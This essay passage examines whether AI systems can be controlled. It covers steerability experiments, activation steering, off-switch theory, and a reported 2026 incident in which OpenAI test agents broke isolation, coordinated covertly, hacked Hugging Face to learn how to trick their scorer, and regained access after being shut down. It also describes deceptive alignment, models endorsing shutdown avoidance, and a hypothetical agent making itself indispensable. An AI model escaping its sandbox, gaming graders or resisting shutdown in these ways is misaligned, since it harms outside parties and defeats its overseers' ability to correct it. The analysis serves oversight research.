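Qwen3-4B was fully controllable on two tasks and almost uncontrollable on the third. Without the worked examples, none of the three models covered the whole range of formality within five turns. The opening mattered too. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number, but it failed from some openings, and a high average accuracy hides such failures. (For Gemma3-4B's odd and even numbers the table follows the paper's appendix. The main text counts that result as strong.)

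Larger Qwen models covered more of the formality range, with coverage rising steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for stories of random formality.

Feedback did not always help either. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen3-4B for a story that was 96.31% formal and got one that scored 99.72%. The user replied that this was too formal and gave both figures, but the next three attempts scored 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%. All four stories were within the tolerance of 0.1, but the corrections hardly moved the score, even though they changed the wording each time.

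The image generators in the study show that reach alone does not make a model steerable. Two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation delivered was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues call them "theoretically controllable" in the appendix but say in the main text that saturation is not controllable. These verdicts conflict because an outcome counts as reachable if any command produces it, even a command for something else. By that standard, the deaf mail agent, which ignored its commands and picked one of four behaviours at random, would have full coverage. Coverage should therefore be reported with a measure of how closely outputs follow requests, as Cheng and colleagues do.

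The conclusion that controllability is fragile seems right for small models on such tasks. But few people need control precise enough to make a story 96.31% formal, and all the models in the study were much smaller than today's leading ones. The more lasting finding is that success on one task did not reliably predict success on another.

### Steering from the inside

An overseer with access to a model's internals can steer it by changing its *activations* instead of relying on prompts. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that goes with a behaviour, for instance by subtracting the average activations for texts without the behaviour from the average for texts with it. In *activation steering*, they add this direction to the activations while the model is running. The overseer can then strengthen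 or weaken the behaviour by degrees, which is hard to do with a prompt.

Prompting a model still works better overall than steering it by changing its internal activations. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 steering methods on two Gemma models, using 15 measures that included fluency, mathematical reasoning and resistance to misuse. They measured side effects as the drop in score from the unsteered model to the steered model on the same prompts. No activation method made a model express the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without also causing more side effects. One of the strongest methods raised expression of the concept by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 once they were put on a common scale. Stronger steering generally did more damage.

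Steering a model towards one behaviour often changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours in turn and scored the effect on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median side effect moved a score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, while steering in random directions moved scores by about 0.007. Most of the variation came from one trade-off between elaborate and terse answers.

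Many of these effects run only one way. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Engineers often check whether a steering direction is safe by measuring how similar it is to the direction for another behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. This similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it cannot predict opposite effects like these, and it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by modelling how the change made by steering spreads through the network. Without doing any steering, they correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases.

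Some side effects concern safety. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that suppressing a model's refusals consistently worsened its social behaviour, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Automatic scoring can miss other side effects. In one example from *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), researchers steered a model so strongly towards following an instruction about verb tense that its answer passed the automatic check but no longer meant what it should.

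### Gauges and handles

A model can represent a concept clearly in its activations without giving an overseer a way to steer the model. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge tracks the fuel well, but pushing the needle adds no petrol. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, worked out what makes an internal structure usable for steering.

They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to the words that go with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small push along a direction in the activations, the change in this probability is approximately

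capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

*Capacity* is how much the push changes the model's output in any way. *Responsiveness* depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is *P*, responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), which is largest when *P* is one half. *Alignment* is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the words the push favours and the words that belong to the concept.

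If refusal words have a probability of 20%, responsiveness is 0.4. With a capacity of 0.1 and an alignment of 0.5, the push adds 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, and the probability rises to 22%. If the alignment is −0.5, the probability falls to 18%, so a push towards "refusal" makes refusal less likely. If refusal words start at 1%, responsiveness is only 0.1, and a push with the same capacity and an alignment of 0.5 adds half a percentage point.

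Shafran and Geva tested this on four models with 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of text. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of those available. A *probe* is a simple detector that researchers train to recognise a concept. It uses whichever direction best separates texts with the concept from texts without it, even if the rest of the model doesn't use that direction. A direction that is excellent for detecting a concept can therefore be useless for steering.

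Restricting the probes to high-capacity directions improved steering by a median of 29%. The gain ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma. The restricted probes were still accurate, with a median of 90.4%, down from 93.8%.

However, no fixed direction works equally well everywhere. The direction that best promoted a concept in one passage kept at most about 40% of the alignment of the second passage's own best direction when the researchers used it there. A steering method that passes its test on one set of texts may therefore have a weak effect on another, or even the opposite effect.

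Responsiveness is the factor that causes the most difficulty for an overseer. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of words that were already the most likely, so steering mostly strengthened what the model might have written anyway. It is weakest when an overseer needs unlikely words, such as a refusal from a model that is about to comply. She may still get the refusal over several sentences, because a small change early on can make later words more likely. But she has less control than tests suggest if they use examples where the model already tends towards the behaviour she wants.

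### Steerable by whom?

A model that responds well to its users' commands may respond just as well to an attacker's. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, distinguishes *authorised* steerability (how reliably builders and users can get the behaviour they intend) from *unauthorised* steerability (how easily attackers can get behaviour the builders have ruled out).

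His test concerns instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems with very different goals tend to adopt the same means, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. He used 76 scenarios that invite such behaviour and added one of two short endings to each prompt. In one he urged the model to finish its task without interruption and preserve its ability to act, and in the other he required it to be open and comply with human overrides. Another language model then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed the unwanted means. The table shows the share of responses that did.

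| Qwen3 model | Urged to keep going | Told to accept overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, respond least to either ending. Such training seems to make a model easier to steer in both directions.

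Hoscilowicz also concludes that greater capability need not weaken control, since the larger trained models showed less of the unwanted behaviour under the safe ending. The evidence is weak, because the percentages for the trained models match counts out of 71, which makes the drop from 4.2% to 2.8% a difference of one response. He warns against reading much into differences of a few points, and two sizes of one model family could not settle the question.

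His main results also include no run without an ending, so they don't show how much each ending changed the models' behaviour. If 30B Instruct would endorse the unwanted means in 5% of scenarios by default, nearly all the steering comes from the other ending, whereas if the default is 75%, nearly all of it comes from the safe ending. The safe ending also named much of what the judge was looking for, including deception, evading monitoring, resisting shutdown and self-replication. The result shows that the trained models follow a specific prohibition in a short written exercise, but an overseer could write such a prohibition only for behaviour they had foreseen.

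Even a perfect score in such a test would not show that the overseer has control, because nobody else is giving commands. Suppose she adds the safe ending to every conversation with 30B Instruct, and in one conversation in ten a stranger manages to replace it with the other ending. The model is exactly as steerable as before, but the share of unwanted responses rises from 2.8% to 0.9 × 2.8% + 0.1 × 81.7% = 10.7%. Three-quarters of them come from the conversations the stranger changed. In Ashby's terms, other people's commands are disturbances, so to find out whether the overseer has control, a tester should measure her hit rate while others are trying to get something else.

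Making the model less responsive to everyone would not help, because the overseer would lose her influence as well as the stranger. Hoscilowicz calls this a dilemma between safety, which needs a model that its builders can stop and correct, and security, which needs one that attackers cannot redirect. The dilemma is most severe for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Researchers are trying to remove dangerous abilities from models, or to build models that stop working properly when someone tampers with them. Hoscilowicz writes that, for now, the only widely used solution is to keep the parameters private and let people use the model through the company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and update its safeguards.

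A developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot send commands to the copies on other people's computers, though each copy may be under the firm control of whoever runs it. The model would get the same score in a steerability test on the developer's servers as on someone else's computer, but the developer controls only the copy on its own servers.

### What a passed test leaves open

Suppose a developer holds back an agent's release because it found in testing that the agent does not reliably stay within its authorised scope (what it has permission to do).

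A failure like this is stronger evidence than a success, because a few clear violations are enough to show that a model does not reliably stay within its limits, while a clean record shows only that it did so in the cases tested. The developer therefore had stronger grounds for holding the agent back than it would have had for releasing it if the tests had gone well.

One reason is that a model may recognise a test. Hoscilowicz mentions the hypothesis of *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during evaluation because doing so serves its own objective. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten, and complies whenever it recognises a test and 60% of the time otherwise. It will comply 96% of the time in tests and 60% in use. Running more tests of the same kind will only make the tester more certain of the 96%. Failures are harder to dismiss on these grounds, though a model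 that mistakes a test for a game might behave worse in it than in real use.

The tests are also short. Hoscilowicz scored one response to each prompt, Chang and colleagues a single rewrite, and Cheng and colleagues at most five turns. An agent may take hundreds of actions without anyone checking them. If it has a 99.9% chance of staying within its limits at each step, and the steps are independent, it has only a 37% chance of doing so for 1,000 steps. Real steps are not independent, and an overseer who notices an early slip can correct it. But some failures occur only in long tasks. Yue's agent lost her instruction when the software summarised an overlong conversation, which could not have happened in a test of five short messages.

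Finally, the overseer may need a command that nobody has tried. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only for the chosen commands, openings and measure. Better wording may reach outcomes outside the controllable set, and some outcomes inside it may be unreachable from a different kind of opening. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence about unfamiliar inputs. When they gave the steered models prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering often still produced the target concept, but the answers lost more relevance and fluency than they did in English, which an overseer could miss by checking only that a command still works.

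Rare outcomes are even harder to catch. The formality test needs only 104 conversations because it ignores anything that happens less than 5% of the time. By the same formula, catching an outcome that occurs once in a thousand conversations takes about 5,300 conversations from each opening, and catching a one-in-a-million outcome takes 5.3 million. A model that holds a million conversations a day would produce a one-in-a-million outcome about once a day.

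## Is the power to switch a system off enough to count as control?

Tests miss rare failures, so overseers often rely on being able to stop a system once it goes wrong. An off switch lets them control only whether the system runs, and even a working switch gives them that control only if they notice the problem in time and can do without the system.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement in AI decisions by its place in the chain of causes. They call a person *in the loop*, and compare her to a gate, if the system cannot produce a decision without her. A bank clerk has this role if the lending system waits for him to confirm every loan. They call a person *on the loop*, and compare her to a switch, if the system produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. A supervisor has this role if the lending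 system grants loans by itself while she watches and can reverse them.

The two differ most when the person does nothing. The bank stops lending if the clerk falls asleep, but keeps lending if the supervisor does.

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of overseer by when they can intervene. A *synchronous* overseer watches the system while it runs and can change the decision it is making. An *asynchronous* overseer reads the logs at the end of the day or week, so she can change only later decisions. An *anticipatory* overseer sets limits in advance and revises them based on what the system has done. Without the requirement to revise, any engineer who had set a limit would count as an overseer.

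One driver can have several of these roles in the same self-driving car. She is a gate if the car waits for her to confirm each lane change, and a synchronous switch if it picks a route that she can override. In an emergency, the car brakes faster than she could react, so she is not a switch at that moment. But she is an anticipatory switch if she can adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes.

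Neither position makes a person effective. A person is a switch if an intervention available to her would change the decision, whether or not she knows about it. By that standard, Yue was a switch even on her sofa, if one word from her phone would have stopped her agent. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term *human oversight* for people who are prepared for the job and able to monitor the system and intervene, so that they substantially reduce its risks. They don't specify how much reduction counts as substantial.

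An approval gate can be just as ineffective. Suppose the lending system makes 1,000 decisions a day, 50 of them wrong. A clerk who must confirm them all in an eight-hour day has just under half a minute for each. If he approves everything, all 50 errors go through. A supervisor who reads only the 100 most doubtful cases has nearly five minutes for each. If those cases include 40 of the errors and she catches 30, only 20 go through. She has more control over the number of errors than the clerk, even though he could have blocked any loan.

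Baum and Laux draw a conclusion about EU law from this. The data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a clerk who clicks "approve" a thousand times a day may satisfy its wording. The AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which may protect the public better even though the overseer need not touch most decisions. But oversight is difficult. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in a 1983 article on the ironies of automation that automation often makes the remaining human task harder while giving people less practice at it.

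### Noticing and stopping

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight differently. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs, such as a programmed limit or a shutdown procedure. They use "oversight" for governance and for reviewing what the system has done, often to find failures, repair them or give managers a reason to avoid the next one.

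Their main point is that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. An alarm that flags unusual behaviour is a form of oversight, but it cannot prevent harm unless the person who hears it can stop or restrict the system. Conversely, a shutdown procedure is of little use if nobody notices that it is needed.

They suggest a simple way to measure the whole arrangement, by multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose a team monitors 90% of an agent's runs, notices half of the failures in them, and stops 80% of those in time. It then deals with 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of failures. A faultless off switch would raise this to 45%. Keeping the old switch but noticing 90% of failures would raise it to 65%, so a company in this position should spend its money on better detection.

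The arrangement can also stop working without anyone changing it. In one of Manheim and Homewood's examples, a self-driving car responds to a fault by pulling over and waiting for instructions. This design is sensible while somebody is in the car to notice. If the operator starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside, the safety feature works as before, but the car may sit at the roadside without anyone knowing.

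### How an obedient agent can avoid shutdown

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) set out three conditions that must hold for an off switch to protect the person holding it. In their model, an agent first acts in a way that may affect the human or her options. She then decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the agent decides whether to stop or continue. *U* is the value of the outcome to her, with zero as neutral.

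*Obedience* means that the agent always shuts down if she asks. In symbols,

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 means that the agent has shut down, along with any further agents it has created. The "do" marks an intervention, so the condition covers requests she would not normally make. Without it, an agent that never received a request would pass. The further agents matter because, as Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points out, an agent that has copied itself may go on affecting the world after it shuts down.

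*Vigilance* means that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to be worse off if the agent continues than if it stops. She may also ask at other times.

*Caution* means that shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave her below the neutral level. In symbols, E[U] ≥ 0 if S is set to 0.

An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent leaves the human no worse off than neutral on average. A vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient agent then stops. The agent therefore does at least as well as one that always shuts down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is no worse than neutral.

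Obedience and vigilance alone would not be enough, because an agent can make itself indispensable. Suppose a company hands its payroll to an agent.

1. At first the old payroll software still works, so switching the agent off would leave the company at 0.
2. The agent moves the records into a format of its own and deletes the old software. Switching it off would now mean that nobody gets paid, which would cost the company 100.
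3. The agent begins to make mistakes that will cost the company 40.
4. The manager compares a loss of 40 with a loss of 100 and leaves the agent running.

The agent would stop at once if she asked, so it is obedient. She is right not to ask, because stopping it would make things worse, so she is vigilant too. Yet the company loses 40 and would have been better off without the agent. Requiring the agent to be cautious as well rules out this outcome. If the agent had kept the old software in working order, she would have switched the agent off in step 4 and the company would have lost nothing.

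From then on, the agent's mistakes could cost the company up to 100 before the manager had good reason to stop it. A sensible overseer will therefore tolerate harm from a system up to the cost of switching it off. The agent needn't have planned this. The manager would face the same choice if the company itself had scrapped the old software to save the licence fee.

Vigilance also guarantees less than the word suggests, because it depends on what the overseer knows. Suppose she gains 1 from each of 99 runs in 100 and loses 50 on the other. A run is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49 on average, so if she can't tell which run is harmful, she has no reason to stop any of them. She still counts as vigilant, and the guarantee that she gains on average holds, but the harmful run goes ahead. An alarm that identified that run would let her stop it and raise the average to 0.99.

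An agent could instead work out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not it is asked to. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what he requests, but still works out when he would be better off without it and shuts down then. If the user changes his mind and simply wants the chatbot to obey him, it fails him. An obedient chatbot with a vigilant user would still serve him after any such change of mind, as long as he stayed as watchful as before. This is a good reason to prefer instructable agents, although they need constant supervision.

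Nobody yet knows a reliable way to build an off switch for an AI system. Carey and Everitt show that three earlier proposals work only under strong assumptions. Their own algorithm needs to know when the human ought to ask for shutdown, which depends on the human's true values. A designer who knew those values could build an agent to pursue them directly, and would then have much less need for an off switch. Their definition of control is more useful than their algorithm, as a standard for judging other methods.

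### Refusal or confusion?

A tester can check obedience by sending shutdown requests and counting how often the agent stops. But a refusal may have an innocent cause. Suppose she tells an agent to finish ten tasks and, after the seventh, tells it that its machine is about to shut down. If the agent prevents the shutdown and finishes the tasks, it may be resisting her, or it may have treated the first instruction as more important.

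She can repeat the test with a clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the tasks. Unclear instructions were probably the cause if the rate of refusal falls from, say, 30% to zero, and probably were not if it stays near 30%. Even a fall to zero would not show what the agent would do when more is at stake than three unfinished tasks.

Carey and Everitt's definition ignores the agent's motive. They regard this as an advantage, because a tester can apply the definition without access to the agent's internals. For the overseer, a confused agent that keeps running is as disobedient as a defiant one. The cause matters when fixing the problem, because clearer wording fixes confusion but not resistance. Even for confusion, clearer wording is a weak solution if people who need to stop an agent in a hurry write messages like Yue's.

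The definition requires obedience every time, which no number of trials can establish. A single agent that ignores 1% of requests to stop may be tolerable if its overseer can cut its power. If she has to stop 1,200 such agents, about a dozen will keep running.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another.

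*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR with a member of Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a shared software service. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly a way to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it.

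An overseer needs four things to stop a system in such a case. She must notice that something is wrong (*detection*) and know which system is responsible (*attribution*). Someone with the right to stop it must decide to do so (*authority*), and there must be a way to carry out the decision (*interruption*). OpenAI's August technical report shows that different requirements were missing at different times.

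| Date | Events | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the hacking test. On-call staff advise that they need not stop the run | A decision to stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the shared service, takes it offline and resumes testing two days later | An understanding of what the agents were doing |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet and, from 11 July, attack Hugging Face | Detection at OpenAI |
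| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Attribution |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it stops the test | Time, since the attack ended a week earlier |

On 27 June OpenAI had detected the activity and knew which test it came from, so it could presumably have stopped the run. The advice to let it continue looks bad in hindsight. In fairness to the staff, a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious traffic, but the responders had also seen the agents using the shared service as an improvised message board, which was not part of the test. In late May, another team had noticed both similar messages and forbidden internet access. When the service failed in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the message board's significance. The people who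 needed this information for their decision therefore lacked it, even though the company had it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and over two days it blocked the weaknesses it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had found a new way to leave each other messages and a new route to the internet. OpenAI's intervention had a large influence on the agents, since it forced them to change their methods, but they were soon doing the same kind of thing again.

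During the attack, OpenAI could have switched the agents off but did not know that they were attacking anyone. Hugging Face could cut them off from its own servers, and did so on 13 July, but could not switch them off. The speed of the attack made this worse. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. An overseer who read the logs once a day could easily have missed all of it.

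A large share of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that would help trick the scorer. METR does not know why the runs ended, so the fall in activity is not evidence that anyone was in control.

The attack was traced to OpenAI almost by accident. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems, which had no apparent link to Hugging Face. The investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

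Once OpenAI knew, it acted quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but it then found one more version still in use, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI had full authority over its own machines and still took nine days to find everything it wanted to stop.

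The incident hardly tested whether the agents would obey. They tried many times to deceive the automatic graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. The overseers mainly lacked the knowledge they needed to be vigilant. This account of who knew what relies on OpenAI's own report, because METR did not examine the company's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal starting date, but almost everything it reviewed dates from 7 July or later.

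OpenAI already offers its customers an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks any action that needs special permissions before the agent carries it out, and either blocks it or asks the user. A model can keep up with the agents, which a human clerk could not. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI says, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined. That is encouraging, but those runs took place without a reviewer, and agents that worked around one set of barriers might learn to work around another.

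### When people depend on the system

OpenAI could stop its hacking test and accept a delay, because no hospital or bank relied on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) considers what happens when people do rely on a system, and lists six factors that determine their capacity to intervene. Four correspond roughly to what was needed in the Hugging Face case: whether people can observe what the system does, locate the process responsible, find someone with the authority to stop it, and isolate or interrupt the relevant parts. The other two are how far important services depend on the system and whether there is an independent fallback.

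Dependence can take away control without changing anyone's formal powers. An organisation may keep the legal right to switch a system off and physical access to the machine, but be unable to use either because it has no workable alternative to the system. The payroll manager faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system running an electricity network, where pulling the plug may be dangerous.

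Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallbacks, staff who can still do the work, and tested procedures for switching over. Independence makes it less likely that all the fallbacks fail at once. If two backup systems each fail one time in 20, for unrelated reasons, both fail together one time in 400. If both rely on the same network and fail only when it does, they fail together one time in 20, and the second adds nothing. Running extra copies of the AI system itself keeps the service going but can make control harder, because the overseer has more to find and stop.

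A good fallback also lets people act sooner. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that overseers can stop a system as a precaution when they see a warning, before they understand the problem. How often they will do so depends on how much disruption a false alarm would cause. A hospital that can return to its old procedures within minutes can switch off an AI system on suspicion alone, but one that would have to cancel operations will want proof, and may get it too late. A fallback costs money even in years when nobody needs it, so it is an obvious target for budget cuts.

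Sienicki and Sienicki do not weight the six factors or say how they combine, so a hospital can't use their analysis to judge whether a fallback that handles 60% of its patients is enough. The hospital could learn more by switching the system off for an hour on a quiet day.

### What switching off leaves behind

A successful shutdown can be very valuable because it stops what the system is doing. OpenAI's action on 20 July came too late for Hugging Face, but it cut off agents that had gained control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure the day before.

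Switching a system off does not make it do anything else. The payroll manager wants correct payslips, and switching the agent off cannot produce them. Her position resembles that of the overseer whose mail agent reliably obeyed only "stop", which gave the overseer's commands 0.81 of a possible 2 bits of influence. The payroll manager can try to redirect the agent by stopping it, changing it and starting it again, but she has to know what to change. OpenAI went through this cycle between 5 and 7 July and changed the wrong thing, or at least not enough. Its later experiments suggest a better way to steer the models, which is to run them with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. According to OpenAI's own preliminary figures, this could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test by a factor of more than 100.

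Shutting a system down also does not undo what it has already done. The agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and collected its credentials. Ending their runs did not make the code private again, and Hugging Face had to replace credentials that the agents had taken.

What a program leaves behind can also help another program after the first one has stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across material the earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. Carey and Everitt write that a shutdown should ideally end an agent's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user. Stopping the runs did neither, so OpenAI had to wipe the compromised machines, remove the access the agents had set up, and start rebuilding the cluster.

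## How can one tell whether an organisation still answers to those meant to direct it?

A tester can send an AI agent a thousand stop commands in an afternoon. Nobody can test a ministry that way, so people usually judge whether an organisation is under control by its past record, which may be of little help. If a legislature has not corrected an agency for ten years, the agency may be doing exactly what the legislature wants, or it may be so far beyond control that the legislature has stopped trying to correct it. Social scientists call these explanations *observationally equivalent* because the record fits both equally well.

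### Congress and the runaway agency

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In the 1970s it sued the largest oil producers and cereal makers, investigated businesses from used-car dealers to funeral homes, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. By 1979 many people in Washington thought it was out of control. Scholars who believed that regulators ran themselves pointed out that Congress seldom held hearings on them, reviewed their budgets and appointments only superficially, and often knew little about their work.

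In their 1982 article *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran replied that effective control would look much the same. A congressional committee can reward an agency through its budget, influence appointments long before the confirmation hearing, and have its staff monitor the agency informally. Public hearings and investigations take a lot of effort, so the committee saves them for agencies that get out of hand. The better this threat works, the less often anyone sees the committee carry it out, because the agency works out what its overseers would punish and avoids it, much as Ingham's central banker adopted the autocrat's policy without waiting for orders.

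This shows only that a lack of hearings can't settle the question. Weingast and Moran therefore compared the FTC's choice of cases with the wishes of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those wishes by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives to members of Congress. The scores alone predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee's score was higher, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under the older Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Weingast and Moran then turned the argument into a formal model and tested it against the theory of independent agencies.

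After the 1976 election, the FTC had almost entirely new overseers. The Senate subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average score fell from 57 to 26, while that of the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped the rules on children's advertising and the most controversial investigations. Weingast and Moran concluded that the FTC had followed its earlier overseers, whose policy the new ones were reversing. They rejected the critics' claim that the FTC had defied Congress for a decade. As late as 1977, Congress was still scolding it for moving too slowly.

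However, their estimates end in 1976, just before the change that would have tested the theory best. They predicted that the new subcommittee would cause a drastic fall in the share of Truth-in-Lending cases, but by their account, the agency did not adjust until Congress punished it. They attribute the delay to the many proceedings already "in the pipeline" and perhaps to the FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, a former Senate aide who had written much of the legislation he now administered. Both explanations are plausible, but the agency would have behaved the same way if it had shared its first overseers' aims and cared nothing for their authority. Perhaps one can say only that Congress could redirect the FTC within about four years by using its strongest measures, and that nobody showed it could do so faster or with milder ones.

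It matters which theory is right, because each calls for different reforms. Congress had written a *legislative veto* into 193 statutes, which let it cancel an agency's rule without passing a new law, but Weingast and Moran saw no noticeable improvement in the agencies concerned. If an agency already follows its committee, giving the committee another tool only gives the same few people more control over the agency. Weingast and Moran thought the fault lay in Congress, because a committee may want something different from the rest of Congress.

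### Who else was giving orders?

The political scientist Terry Moe objected in 1987 that the theory showed how Congress might control an agency but gave no reason to expect that it would. Members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they will correct an agency only if voters are likely to care. This summary of his argument comes from Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of old graduate-student notes that carries a warning not to rely on it.

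Moe also pointed out that an agency has several overseers, including the president, the White House budget office, the committees and Congress as a whole. In his account, the FTC's turn to consumer protection owed more to President Nixon, who appointed two chairmen to clear out staff who had got their jobs through political connections. Congress went along, though some members resisted because they wanted those jobs for their supporters. If Moe is right, the match between the subcommittee's scores and the FTC's cases overstates the subcommittee's influence, because Nixon's appointees would have changed the caseload anyway. The mail agent that deleted spam unasked posed the same problem, since its behaviour matched commands that had no effect on it.

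Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, from the same collection of notes, reports that the statistics also had serious problems and that Weingast and Moran redid the whole analysis with Randall Calvert in 1986. The original premise may have been wrong too. Mitchell (1984), in *Federal Trade Commission policy making and Congress, 1970-1983*, found that congressional oversight of the FTC was thorough, so people who inferred neglect from the small number of hearings may have used the wrong measure.

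### Changing the overseer's wishes

While an organisation is already doing what its overseer wants, she cannot tell whether it is obeying or ignoring her. If what she wants changes, an obedient organisation should change what it does.

Suppose a country has two factory inspectorates, one in the north and one in the south. Each brings 100 cases a year against unsafe factories, which is exactly what the minister wants. A new minister then takes office and wants 60 from each. The next year the northern inspectorate brings 62 cases and the southern one brings 99. The north has cut 38 of the 40 cases she wanted cut, or 95%, while the south has cut one, or 2.5%.

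Chance alone is unlikely to explain the north's fall. If cases arise independently, a yearly count of around 100 will typically vary by about 10 either way (the square root of 100), and a fall of 38 is nearly four times that. But the minister may not have caused it. A recession could have closed factories, a court ruling could have made cases harder to win, or factories could have become safer. Voters may also have turned against regulation, which both brought the new minister to power and made the inspectors more cautious.

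A comparison group helps to rule these out. Suppose a neighbouring country has a similar economy and inspectorates, but its minister has not changed. The new minister's effect is then the change at home minus the change in the neighbouring country.

| Cases per inspectorate next door | Effect on the north | Effect on the south |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 100 | −38 | −1 |
| Fall from 100 to 70 | 62 − 70 = −8 | 99 − 70 = +29 |

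In the second row, the recession or whatever else reduced cases next door explains most of the north's apparent obedience. The south's figure held steady when it should have fallen to about 70 without any instruction, so the inspectors may have stepped up their work *because* the new minister wanted less of it. This assumes that case numbers in the two countries would have moved together if neither had changed its minister. An investigator can check whether they did in earlier years but can't be certain that they would have this time.

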